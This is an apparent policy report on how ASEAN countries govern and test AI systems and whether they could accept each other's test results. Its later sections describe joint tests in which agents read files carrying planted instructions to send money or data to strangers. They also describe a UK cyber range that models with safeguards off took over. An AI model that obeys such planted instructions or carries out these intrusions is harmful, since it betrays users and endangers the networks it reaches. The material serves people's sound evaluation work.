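Southeast Asia has no common way to test whether AI systems are safe. By December 2026 ASEAN had published two voluntary guides and a roadmap, declared an AI safety network, and signed a treaty on the digital economy that includes cooperation on AI. Judging by published accounts, none of these requires a member to test an AI system or to accept another member's test.

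An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. A tester might ask a chatbot 1,000 questions in Malay about making weapons and count how often it helps, or check whether software that reads chest X-rays misses more tuberculosis in older patients. To share such tests, countries would have to agree on which test to use, what counts as a pass and whose laboratory to trust, much as they would for lamps.

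| Instrument | Date | Legal force | What it offers on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Voluntary guidance | General advice to companies |
| Expanded guide on generative AI | January 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Policy advice on testing and assurance |
| Responsible AI Roadmap, 2025–2030 | January 2025 | Voluntary plan | Steps for governments |
| Declaration on the AI Safety Network | 26 October 2025 | Voluntary and non-binding | Shared research and training |
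| Joint statement with Japan | 15 January 2026 | Political commitment | A testing programme and work on benchmarks |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed 14 November 2026 | Legally binding once in force | Cooperation on AI |

### Two guides and a roadmap

The 2024 guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and robustness, for organisations that design or use AI. It also advises them on internal oversight and on how closely a person should supervise an automated decision. ASEAN's secretary-general called it a "baseline standard" for the region in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025).

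The guide is much less specific than the standards ASEAN has endorsed for products. A laboratory can measure whether a lamp gives off more interference than CISPR 15 allows, but "fairness" has several reasonable measures, and they can conflict. Suppose 60 of every 100 loan applicants from one province can repay, and 40 of every 100 from another. A model that approves exactly those people passes a test that compares error rates, because it makes no mistakes in either province, but fails a test that compares approval rates. Two banks could follow the guide, choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

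Digital ministers approved the expanded guide in January 2025. It covers generative AI and gives governments policy advice under nine headings, including "testing and assurance" and "incident reporting". Singapore had used the same nine headings in its own generative AI framework the year before. ASEAN often borrows existing texts, but this time it borrowed from a member. Krasner's account suggests that a well-prepared country will shape the shared document. However, this is weak evidence of Singapore's influence, because the other members gave up nothing by accepting voluntary advice.

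The ministers approved the Responsible AI Roadmap, which is for policymakers and runs to 2030, at the same time. Kao describes the roadmap and the expanded guide as practical tools for putting responsible AI into effect.

The Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* accepts that a soft approach leaves room to experiment and lets all the region's economies take part. It argues that ASEAN also needs a regional review mechanism and a national AI office in each member state, or the voluntary principles could "slip into insignificance." The review mechanism is the more useful proposal because ASEAN could survey AI developers about what governments have put into practice, as ICH surveys drug companies, without gaining any power over governments.

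### A safety network without a launch date

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as AI Safe, and digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) reported the following month that the network's aims included AI safety research, responsible adoption and "harmonised standards across ASEAN".

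National leaders adopted the ASEAN (2025) declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur that October. By then the aim on standards seems to have become softer. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, AI Safe will be voluntary and non-binding, will respect national sovereignty, and will encourage "alignment with regional principles and international standards." CADE describes four main functions:

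- sharing knowledge
- coordinating research
- bringing different disciplines together
- supporting national and regional safeguards for AI

The third and fourth are broad enough to include work on evaluations, but CADE does not mention running tests, accrediting laboratories or setting a pass mark. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* files the declaration under "design and testing standards", but the declaration is less technical than that label suggests.

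AI Safe therefore differs from a national AI safety institute, which ISIS Malaysia describes as a state-backed institute for evaluating the most advanced models. Such an institute needs engineers, computing power and access to models that companies may not have released. A network that organises training and research can do useful work with far less, but it could not tell Thailand's government whether a particular model is safe to use in hospitals.

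The declaration also names universities, companies and civil society as partners. This could matter for testing because local groups may be the first to notice that a chatbot handles Khmer or Tagalog badly.

The declaration left the network's governance and funding to be settled later. It asks ministers to work out how AI Safe will operate and to find a "sustainable funding model", and Malaysia is to coordinate this work and bring back a formal proposal. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) says that the network will support the region's senior digital officials and their AI working group, and that Malaysia will host the network's permanent secretariat. MyDIGITAL, an agency under Malaysia's digital ministry, houses the centre that ran the feasibility study.

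The expected opening date of the ASEAN AI Safety Network has moved back. In August 2025, The Sun Malaysia's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025) reported that a first rollout would come by early 2026. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported that the digital ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration in January 2026, and that Malaysia's minister said the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. It gives no budget or opening date. Six months later, Kao (2026) said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that AI Safe "will be formally established within this year." No public announcement of a formal launch appears to have followed by early December.

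This is not especially slow for ASEAN. Its regional cybersecurity response team opened in Singapore 20 months after members agreed on how it would operate. If AI Safe took as long from the ministers' endorsement, it would open in September 2027. But Singapore covers that team's costs, and Malaysia's offer to host AI Safe's secretariat may not include paying for all of the network's work. If members contributed equally, each share could be no larger than Laos and Timor-Leste can afford.

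### The working group and the programme with Japan

The Hanoi declaration, which ASEAN's digital ministers adopted in January 2026, gives the lead on "policy harmonisation" and collective safety to the Working Group on AI Governance. It describes AI Safe as one of several "supporting mechanisms", so AI Safe will not be in charge of harmonisation even after it opens. The declaration also mentions sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring real uses of AI, and setting up sandboxes, where companies can try out a system under a regulator's supervision.

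The AI working group answers to digital ministries, while ASEAN's committee on product standards, which has long worked with laboratories and test reports, answers to economic ministers. Officials who understand language models may therefore know little about accreditation, and those who understand accreditation probably know little about language models. One obvious place for the two groups to meet would be the standards committee's working group on digital trade.

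Japan is helping the AI working group with testing. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026) commits ministers to deepen their work on AI testing, safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can use to compare systems) and evaluation methods, mainly through the ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. A separate partnership programme with AI Safe will focus on training and other capacity building.

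The statement does not specify which systems the testing programme will cover, who will run the tests or what they will cost. It also does not say whether the programme will produce a shared benchmark or mainly teach officials how to use existing ones. Training would be a reasonable place to start, because a regulator that has never run an evaluation will find it hard to judge someone else's. But even if the training succeeded, members could still use different tests.

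Japan and ASEAN are also mapping the expanded guide to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI that the G7 group of rich democracies issued in 2023. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should identify and reduce risks before they release a system, for example by having testers try to make it misbehave. In rough terms, officials would find the matching advice in ASEAN's guide and note anything that appears in only one of the two texts. A developer that had already documented its tests for the Hiroshima code could then see which parts of the ASEAN guide those documents cover.

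A mapping helps with shared vocabulary, the lowest level of alignment, and might lead to a common report format, but it would not make anyone accept the report. In the statement, Japan and ASEAN also promise more ambitious legal work. They are to cooperate on developing members' "legal and regulatory frameworks" for AI, with an emphasis on stricter scrutiny for riskier uses such as health care, education, finance and public administration. If several members wrote their laws with the same Japanese advisers, those laws might resemble each other even without a regional agreement.

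### What the digital treaty asks for on AI

Unlike everything above, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is legally binding. Ministers from all 11 members signed it in Metro Manila on 14 November 2026, after talks that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that the agreement sets common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI, and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

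It is due to take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Whether every member must first complete its own approval process is less certain. BusinessWorld reported in March 2026 that the text would go through domestic approval in each country, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. If all 11 members must ratify it, one late ratification could cause a long delay, as Thailand's did for the electrical treaty.

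Outsiders could not check the wording when the ministers signed. The text, ratification procedure and specific obligations were still not public on 15 November, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page reports that Philippine labour groups criticised the lack of transparency and asked for public consultations.

Accounts written before the signing agree that the AI provisions are weak. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* places AI in a pillar called "Cooperation on Emerging Technologies". Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), says the provisions set up ways to cooperate and share good practice but "lack binding obligations." If the final text kept that approach, it would require governments to talk to their neighbours about AI, but not to change laws, test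 models or recognise foreign certificates.

The order of the negotiations supports the same conclusion. Members had largely settled the AI provisions by October 2025, while rules on data flows, personal data, digital identity and payments took longer. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada explains that the early topics touched less on national regulation, so members could agree on broad principles. Downs and colleagues would call this a typical case of easy agreement on a shallow commitment. Guzman and Meyer's work on soft law supports a more favourable explanation. Negotiations began in 2023, when AI systems were far less capable, and a detailed duty to test them might have been out of date before the treaty took effect.

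DEFA's work on standards seems to concern trade transactions more than AI. Pitlo (2026), in *ASEAN digital pact opens new space for China-ASEAN cooperation*, says the agreement should harmonise rules on digital identity, electronic invoices and contracts, and customs. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that the first projects could be payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. These look like coordination games, since an electronic invoice is useless if the buyer's software cannot read it. They are good candidates for harmonisation by a body without enforcement powers, but agreement on them will not show whether ASEAN can agree on a safety test.

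Dispute settlement is unlikely to play much part in DEFA. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects the agreement to rely more on coordination, training and gradual implementation. ASEAN's 2019 dispute protocol covers future economic agreements, so a member could perhaps use it unless DEFA provides otherwise. Even then, a panel would find it hard to establish that a government had broken a promise to cooperate, because the government could argue that sending one official to one workshop a year counted as cooperation.

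DEFA might still become useful for AI testing. Members can add protocols, and Cepeda reports that willing countries can go ahead with an initiative while others join when they are ready. For instance, Singapore and Malaysia could try mutual recognition of AI test reports without waiting for Myanmar. They would need a separate agreement, which they could also negotiate without DEFA.

### National rules have started to diverge

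Viet Nam has gone furthest in making AI testing compulsory. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Providers classify their own systems, and high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment before use. An approved body must certify some of these systems, while providers may assess others themselves. Systems already in use when the law took effect have at least a year to comply, and those in health, education and finance have 18 months.

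Singapore has relied on voluntary tools. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing kit that companies can run on their own systems. The kit combines a checklist about the company's processes with technical tests of fairness, robustness and how well people can explain the system's results. It reports the test results but does not set a pass mark. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, is a similar kit for applications built on large language models and uses benchmarks and simulated attacks. Singapore also has a national AI safety institute, which tests models jointly with institutes in other countries.

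Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have mostly issued plans and guidance, with laws in preparation.

| Country | Main instruments | Was AI testing compulsory under them? |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Nam | AI law, in effect since March 2026 | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Singapore | AI Verify (2022) and Project Moonshot (2024) | No |
| Malaysia | National guidelines (2024); a bill in preparation in 2025 | No, under the guidelines |
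| Indonesia | Ministerial circular on AI ethics (2023); draft rules and a roadmap in 2025 | No, under the circular |
| Thailand | National strategy for 2022–2027; consultation on a draft law in 2025 | No, under the strategy |

These countries also want different things from AI. The Sun Malaysia reports, for example, that Malaysia's digital minister wants the country to be an "AI nation" by 2030 that can "possess and lead in AI technology". A government with that aim might welcome regional tests that help its companies export, but might be less keen on tests that only large foreign developers can afford.

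Suppose a company in Singapore sells software that scores loan applicants, and Viet Nam classes it as high-risk. In Singapore, the company can choose whether to run AI Verify and show customers the results, because no general AI law requires it. In Viet Nam, the software needs a conformity assessment before any bank can use it. The assessors might find the AI Verify results helpful, but neither the ASEAN guides nor DEFA's cooperation provisions, as JETRO describes them, would require the assessors to use those results.

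This difference is wider than the one exporters of electrical goods face. Malaysia and Viet Nam start from the same international standards for rice cookers, while ASEAN members have not yet agreed on whether to regulate AI at all.

In cosmetics and medical devices, countries with few existing rules found it easier to adopt the regional ones. Most ASEAN countries still have few rules on AI, but Viet Nam now has risk classes, a certification procedure and officials who run it. It would have to change all three to adopt a different regional system. But the rest of the region could use its law as a model, and a country that wants compulsory testing could copy the risk classes with little effort.

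### What outside powers are offering

ASEAN borrowed most of its product standards from outside the region. For AI, it could borrow from several sources, some of them backed by rival countries.

Australia made the most direct offer. At the ASEAN summit in Manila on 16 November 2026, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a digital partnership to develop AI safety standards, lower regulatory and technical barriers, and train workers. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) describes the announcement as short on detail about funding and implementation. Albanese promoted Australia's standards as world-leading, but the government does not plan to introduce them to parliament until early 2027. They would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls at every stage of development. If parliament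 passes them, ASEAN members could copy or rely on Australia's compulsory tests.

China's offer is broader and is backed by more trade. Its upgraded free trade agreement with ASEAN, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, has a chapter on the digital economy. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says the agreement comes with new initiatives on AI cooperation and digital skills. Kao (2026), speaking in Shanghai, called for closer coordination between ASEAN and China on standards, training, and norms for data and safety. In mid-November, Malaysia called for stronger ASEAN cooperation with China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

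These are statements of intent, and none creates a shared test. Chinese companies may have more influence through what they sell. Pitlo, writing for China's state news agency, notes that Alibaba controls the shopping platform Lazada, TikTok's owner holds more than half of Indonesia's Tokopedia, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand are attracting Chinese companies' data centres. If much of the region's commerce runs on Chinese systems, regulators will have a practical reason to learn how Chinese developers test them.

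The United States has concentrated on supply chains. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition on computer chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure. The Philippines joined as a full signatory in 2026, and Singapore also takes part. The Queenslander reports that another US-led declaration, signed by Australia, Japan and others in the same week as the ASEAN summit, concerned supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology. Neither gives Southeast Asian regulators a method for testing chatbots. The United States influences testing through a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Singapore and NIST published a mapping between that framework and AI Verify in 2023.

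| Partner | What it offers | State of the text on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Testing programme, training, and a mapping to the Hiroshima code | The code exists and is voluntary |
| Australia | Help with developing AI safety standards | Its own law is due in parliament in early 2027 |
| China | AI cooperation under an upgraded trade agreement | General initiative on AI governance |
| United States | Chip and mineral supply chains, AI infrastructure | NIST framework exists and is voluntary |

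Of the four offers, Japan's is the least dramatic and the closest to what the AI working group needs. It concerns evaluation methods, goes through ASEAN's own bodies, and does not require members to choose between Washington and Beijing. Its weakness is that the Hiroshima code gives developers only general guidance, so somebody would still have to write the tests.

The offers do not have to conflict. A regulator could use a Japanese benchmark, rely on an Australian evaluation and buy a Chinese model. But members might repeat the connector problem by each accepting a different partner's methods. The Philippines could end up with tests based on American practice and Cambodia with tests based on Chinese practice, and once each had trained its staff and companies, neither would want to switch.

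### Singapore's turn as chair

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. It has the region's most developed AI testing tools and a clear interest in common rules. In September 2026 its foreign minister told the United Nations that countries need common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

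Singapore's plans for ASEAN focus more on using AI than on testing it. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Singapore wants shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries. It will also build on the Philippines' work to help small firms adopt AI. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore also aims to align the region's approaches to AI governance. That could mean anything from another guide to a common set of tests, depending on how hard Singapore pushes.

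Putting AI adoption ahead of common tests makes sense for the region. Small companies in Laos or Cambodia are more likely to lose business because they cannot use AI than because a neighbouring country rejects their test reports, which few of them have. Adoption could also create demand for common tests later, once companies start selling AI products across borders and run into different national rules.

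A chair can decide what ministers discuss, but it needs every member's agreement to adopt anything. Singapore may also have to persuade its neighbours that tests developed in Singapore, often for English-language systems, suit a public hospital in Surabaya. It may be tempted to look for partners outside the region instead, as it did with its cybersecurity labels. The year will at least offer two occasions for regional work on testing, since DEFA is due to take effect in May and ASEAN still has to get AI Safe running.

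## Can one country rely on another's AI test result?

For most AI safety tests, a country cannot yet rely on a foreign result the way Thailand relies on a rice-cooker report from a listed laboratory in Indonesia. Mutual recognition depends on two competent laboratories getting the same answer when they test the same thing. The lighting round-robin checked this for lamps, where laboratories mainly have to control the power supply, the temperature and their own instruments. An AI system has more settings to control, and the company that runs it controls some of them.

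### What two laboratories have to match

Suppose laboratories in Singapore and Ha Noi each test whether the same chatbot will help someone commit fraud. Their tests could differ in eight ways without either laboratory making a mistake.

| Condition | How the tests could differ |
|---|---|
| Model version | One laboratory tests the May release, the other a June update with the same name. |
| Safeguards | One tests the public product, the other a copy with its filters switched off. |
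| System prompt (standing instructions the model gets before any question) | One tells the model that it works for a bank, the other tells it nothing. |
| Tools | One lets the model search the web and run code, the other only lets it answer. |
| Number of attempts | One asks each question once, the other ten times. |
| Elicitation (effort spent drawing out abilities) | One spends a day adjusting its prompts, the other a month. |
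| Language | One asks in English, the other in Vietnamese. |
| Grader | One uses people to judge the answers, the other a second AI model. |

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. If a model succeeds at a task 30 percent of the time, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report 30 percent, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A regulator might reasonably want the first figure to estimate how often a casual user would succeed, or the second to estimate how often a criminal who keeps trying would.

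A product name does not identify a model precisely enough. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers published by NAAIMES, a network of government institutes, warns that copies of the same model hosted by different companies can differ materially in ability. For example, one host may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Answers can also vary from run to run, even when the tester turns the model's randomness setting to zero. If an AI regulator had the same right as electrical regulators to recheck a changed model, it might have to use that right every few weeks.

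Elicitation is probably the hardest condition to standardise. Under the guide, testers should grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may prompt each model differently when measuring the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less able. Two laboratories could follow this advice and still end up with different prompts. The guide suggests tuning prompts on 70 to 80 percent of the questions and reporting results only for questions kept aside, so that testers don't fit their prompts to the questions they report on.

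The guide also tells testers what to record, including the model version, host, prompts, settings, safeguards and full logs. If all testers did this, regulators would have the start of a common report format, which is step 2 on the ladder of alignment. A regulator in Ha Noi could then see how the Singapore test differed from its own. But the guide sets no pass mark and doesn't explain how to interpret the results.

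### Ten governments try testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only one from ASEAN.

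The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, apparently the latest, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. Its results came out in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Every member except the United States took part.

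Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes adapted 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They did not translate any into Indonesian, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send money or data to a stranger. A third group was innocent but easy to get wrong, such as a request to post a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

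Singapore tested two models on the tasks with its Moonshot software. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller and free to download. People at the institutes and two other models, C and D, judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

Human graders passed Model A on 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B on 14 to 35 percent. When Models C and D judged the tasks, Model C's verdicts differed from the human graders' on 15 to 36 percent of them and Model D's on 23 to 41 percent, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When an agent started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for carrying out part of the request, but some AI judges passed it because it had not completed the request. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a laboratory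 could not correct for the bias by adjusting every score by the same amount.

Human graders also disagreed. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders forced a pass or fail where others marked the task as impossible to score. Each institute mostly graded its own languages, so part of any difference between the French and Kiswahili results may come from differences between the French and Kenyan graders.

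Even a score for the same model in the same language can depend on which tasks the tester counts. Canada's team reports a 57.1 percent pass rate for Model A in English, while France's reports 60 percent. They don't explain the gap, but leaving eight unscorable tasks out of the total would produce it, since 89 passes are 57 percent of 156 tasks and 60 percent of 148.

Model B's leak rate was about 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers examined the agents' actions and concluded that the models were worse at using tools in Farsi, so they often failed to finish the harmful task. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A Southeast Asian regulator who saw a good score in Khmer or Lao would need to know whether the model had refused the task or tried and failed.

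### What changes a hacking score?

Britain led the other half of the exercise, which tested hacking skills. The British, Australian and EU institutes ran two open models, E and F, on 119 puzzles from two public benchmarks, normally with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time.

Many of the changes had less effect than the testers had expected. The models solved almost no extra puzzles when the testers doubled the amount of text they could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words). Adding instructions to reason step by step did not help. When the testers removed one of the tools for running code, the models usually found a way to work without it. Making the answers more random worsened Model E's performance but not Model F's, so a laboratory could not assume that a setting harmless for one model would be harmless for another.

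The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models solved more than half of the easier set and about a tenth or less of the harder one. On the easier set, a model solved roughly half the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others, so two laboratories that each ran every puzzle once could easily have got different lists of solved puzzles.

Faults in the test itself also lowered scores. One puzzle's instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle needed a file from the internet that the models' computer could not reach. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. Seah and colleagues point out that a better model might have worked around many of these faults.

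Neither half was a strict round-robin. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests and sent out the results for grading, while the hacking analysis compares settings, not institutes. The exercise therefore shows many ways two institutes could disagree, but not how much they would disagree if each ran the whole test alone.

It advises testers to settle ambiguous cases before grading, report each type of risk separately, try out settings on a few tasks first, and check that every task is possible. The models it tested are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but bad file names and lenient graders are still problems.

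### When is a five-point gap real?

Two laboratories can do everything identically and still get different numbers, because each asks only a sample of the questions it could have asked. Suppose the Singapore laboratory puts 200 fraud prompts to the chatbot and finds harmful answers to 8 percent. The Ha Noi laboratory uses 200 different prompts of the same kind and finds 13 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between them would typically vary by chance, is

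√(0.08 × 0.92/200 + 0.13 × 0.87/200) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

The gap is 5 points, about 1.6 standard errors. If the chatbot were equally safe in both tests, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. This evidence is too weak for either government to accuse the other's laboratory of carelessness.

If each laboratory ran 1,000 prompts and got the same percentages, the standard error of the gap would fall to about 1.4 points. The gap would then be more than three and a half standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand, so it would probably be real. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap between 8 and 13 percent, each laboratory would need nearly 600 prompts. The laboratories could also use the same prompts and compare the answers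 one by one, which usually reduces the error without adding prompts.

By the same arithmetic, the third joint exercise was too small to show much about differences between languages. With 156 tasks, treated as separate samples, scores in two languages would need to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Model A's English and Farsi scores differed by just under 10 points.

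Even if the gap between two laboratories' results is not due to chance, governments can't tell from it which result is right. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 8 percent, and Ha Noi's AI grader catches all of them but also flags one harmless answer in 18. Ha Noi will report a rate of about 13 percent. Running more prompts would reduce chance error but not the grader's bias, so the laboratories would have to swap transcripts and grade each other's.

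### A router setting and a hacking result

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a British report published on 1 December, shows how a result depends on test conditions. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. It imitates a research company with many standard defences. Designers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

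OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models more access than the designers intended. The models started without passwords on a machine outside the protected systems and should have had to break into the network's outer computers first. Instead, they could send traffic that seemed to come from inside the network and reach the protected systems directly. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the institute's view that the models in effect began like an attacker who already had a foothold.

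Other conditions also affect what the result means.

| Condition | In the test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra | The public version may behave differently. |
| Safeguards | Off | The public version may refuse. |
| Defenders | Automatic protection, but nobody watching | The test can't show whether a security team would have caught the model. |
| Windows protections | One set off, because it did not work well in the simulation | The network was easier to attack than it could have been. |
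| Elicitation | No human help | A larger budget or a skilled human partner might have achieved more. |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that testing ran from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the model's release.

The test supports the claim that, without safeguards, the model can take over a hardened but unmonitored network once it can reach the systems inside. That is alarming, but a foreign regulator who saw only "12 out of 12" might conclude something broader, that the public product can break into a well-defended company from the outside. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable than the score itself, provided the older model had the same head start, because an error that helps every model equally distorts their absolute scores more than their ranking.

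The institute disclosed the error and plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in the next version, as a recognition scheme would need it to do. Another country would still find the result hard to check. It would need the simulated network and a copy of the model with its safeguards off, and only OpenAI can provide that copy. Publishing the whole simulated network would help other laboratories, but future models might learn the solution in training. The NAAIMES guide recommends keeping questions or answers private for the same reason. But secrecy also limits outside scrutiny of the test, so governments may have to share such tests confidentially with a few trusted laboratories.

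### Standards for the test and for the tester

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish standards on AI and on testing. They have general rules for accrediting testers, but much less guidance on how to test a chatbot.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Competence of testing laboratories of any kind | Published, current edition 2017 |
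| ISO/IEC 17043 | Organisers of comparisons between laboratories | Published, current edition 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify organisations against 42001 | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how accurately AI sorts things into classes | Published 2022 as a technical specification; broader replacement in draft in 2025 |
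| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of how to test AI systems | Published 2025 as a technical specification |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 | Quality of systems that answer text prompts with text | Draft in 2025 |

ASEAN's listed electrical laboratories already meet ISO/IEC 17025, which does not exclude AI. But an accreditation body approves a laboratory for particular test methods, and it expects the laboratory to show that each method works and to estimate the uncertainty of its results. A laboratory can cite CISPR 15 when it tests a lamp, but it would have to justify its own method for testing a chatbot, and two accredited laboratories could choose different methods. ISO/IEC 42006 sets extra competence rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, but no international standard appears to do the same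 for AI testing laboratories.

Governments are filling part of the gap with guidance. The NAAIMES guide builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards institute. NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's AI centre. This seems to fit Krasner's argument that powerful states shape shared standards, though the guide also recommends software from Britain and Singapore, and the other members give up little by following it.

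### Which tests could cross a border first?

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 are the closest to being recognised across borders. The requirements and the rules for certifiers already exist, and accreditation bodies have long recognised each other's work on similar management certificates. But these certificates only show that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, not how its AI systems behave, such as whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud.

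Among tests of the systems themselves, the results easiest for another country to rely on come from narrow tasks with known answers. If doctors have confirmed which of 5,000 chest X-rays show tuberculosis, two laboratories that run the same software on the same images should get almost the same error rate. A regulator in Laos could trust that error rate and still ask whether the images resemble those from Lao patients and machines.

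Automated question sets for general models, the main subject of the NAAIMES guide, come next. A computer can grade multiple-choice answers without a human or AI judge. These tests can measure things relevant to safety, such as how much information a model has about dangerous viruses, but not whether it will give that information to a stranger. The guide warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

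Refusal test results are harder for another country to accept because translation and grading affect them so much. A shared set of prompts with agreed grading rules for Southeast Asian languages would help, and the ASEAN–Japan testing programme could try to produce one. Results from agent tests, expert red teaming, and studies of how much a model helps a human attacker are even harder to accept across borders. The NAAIMES guide covers none of these three, although they come closest to the dangers that most worry safety regulators.

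For these harder tests, a government could practise reliance, as drug regulators do. It would obtain the full record of what the model did and judge it by its own rules, rather than accept a foreign score. The third joint exercise already worked partly this way. Singapore ran the agents, and Kenya's institute graded what they did in Kiswahili. Each country would still need people who can read these records, but it would not need its own copy of the test, the computing power to run it, or a developer willing to switch off the safeguards.

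## What does the record predict for regional AI evaluation without enforcement?

ASEAN's members will probably describe AI tests the same way long before they accept each other's results, and they may never agree on what counts as a pass. They followed roughly that order with medicines. That case and the other sectors support forecasts specific enough to check later.

Timing is the easiest thing to estimate. ASEAN created its standards committee in 1992, and members signed the electrical arrangement in 2002. The medicines group first met in 1999, and members signed the arrangement on factory inspections in 2009. ASEAN set up its AI working group after publishing the 2024 guide, so the same ten-year pace would produce a signed arrangement on AI tests in the mid-2030s. The likelihoods below are rough judgements that start from delays like these.

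| By the end of | Forecast | Main precedent | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | The ASEAN AI Safety Network (AI Safe) formally opens | Regional cybersecurity team, which took 20 months to open | 80% |
| 2028 | ASEAN publishes a common template for reporting AI tests | Medicines dossier | 60% |
| 2029 | Singapore and a government outside ASEAN agree to recognise some of each other's AI test results | Singapore's cybersecurity labels | 45% |
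| 2029 | Singapore has published most of the region's government-run tests of general AI models | Joint drug reviews, which depend heavily on Malaysia | 85% |
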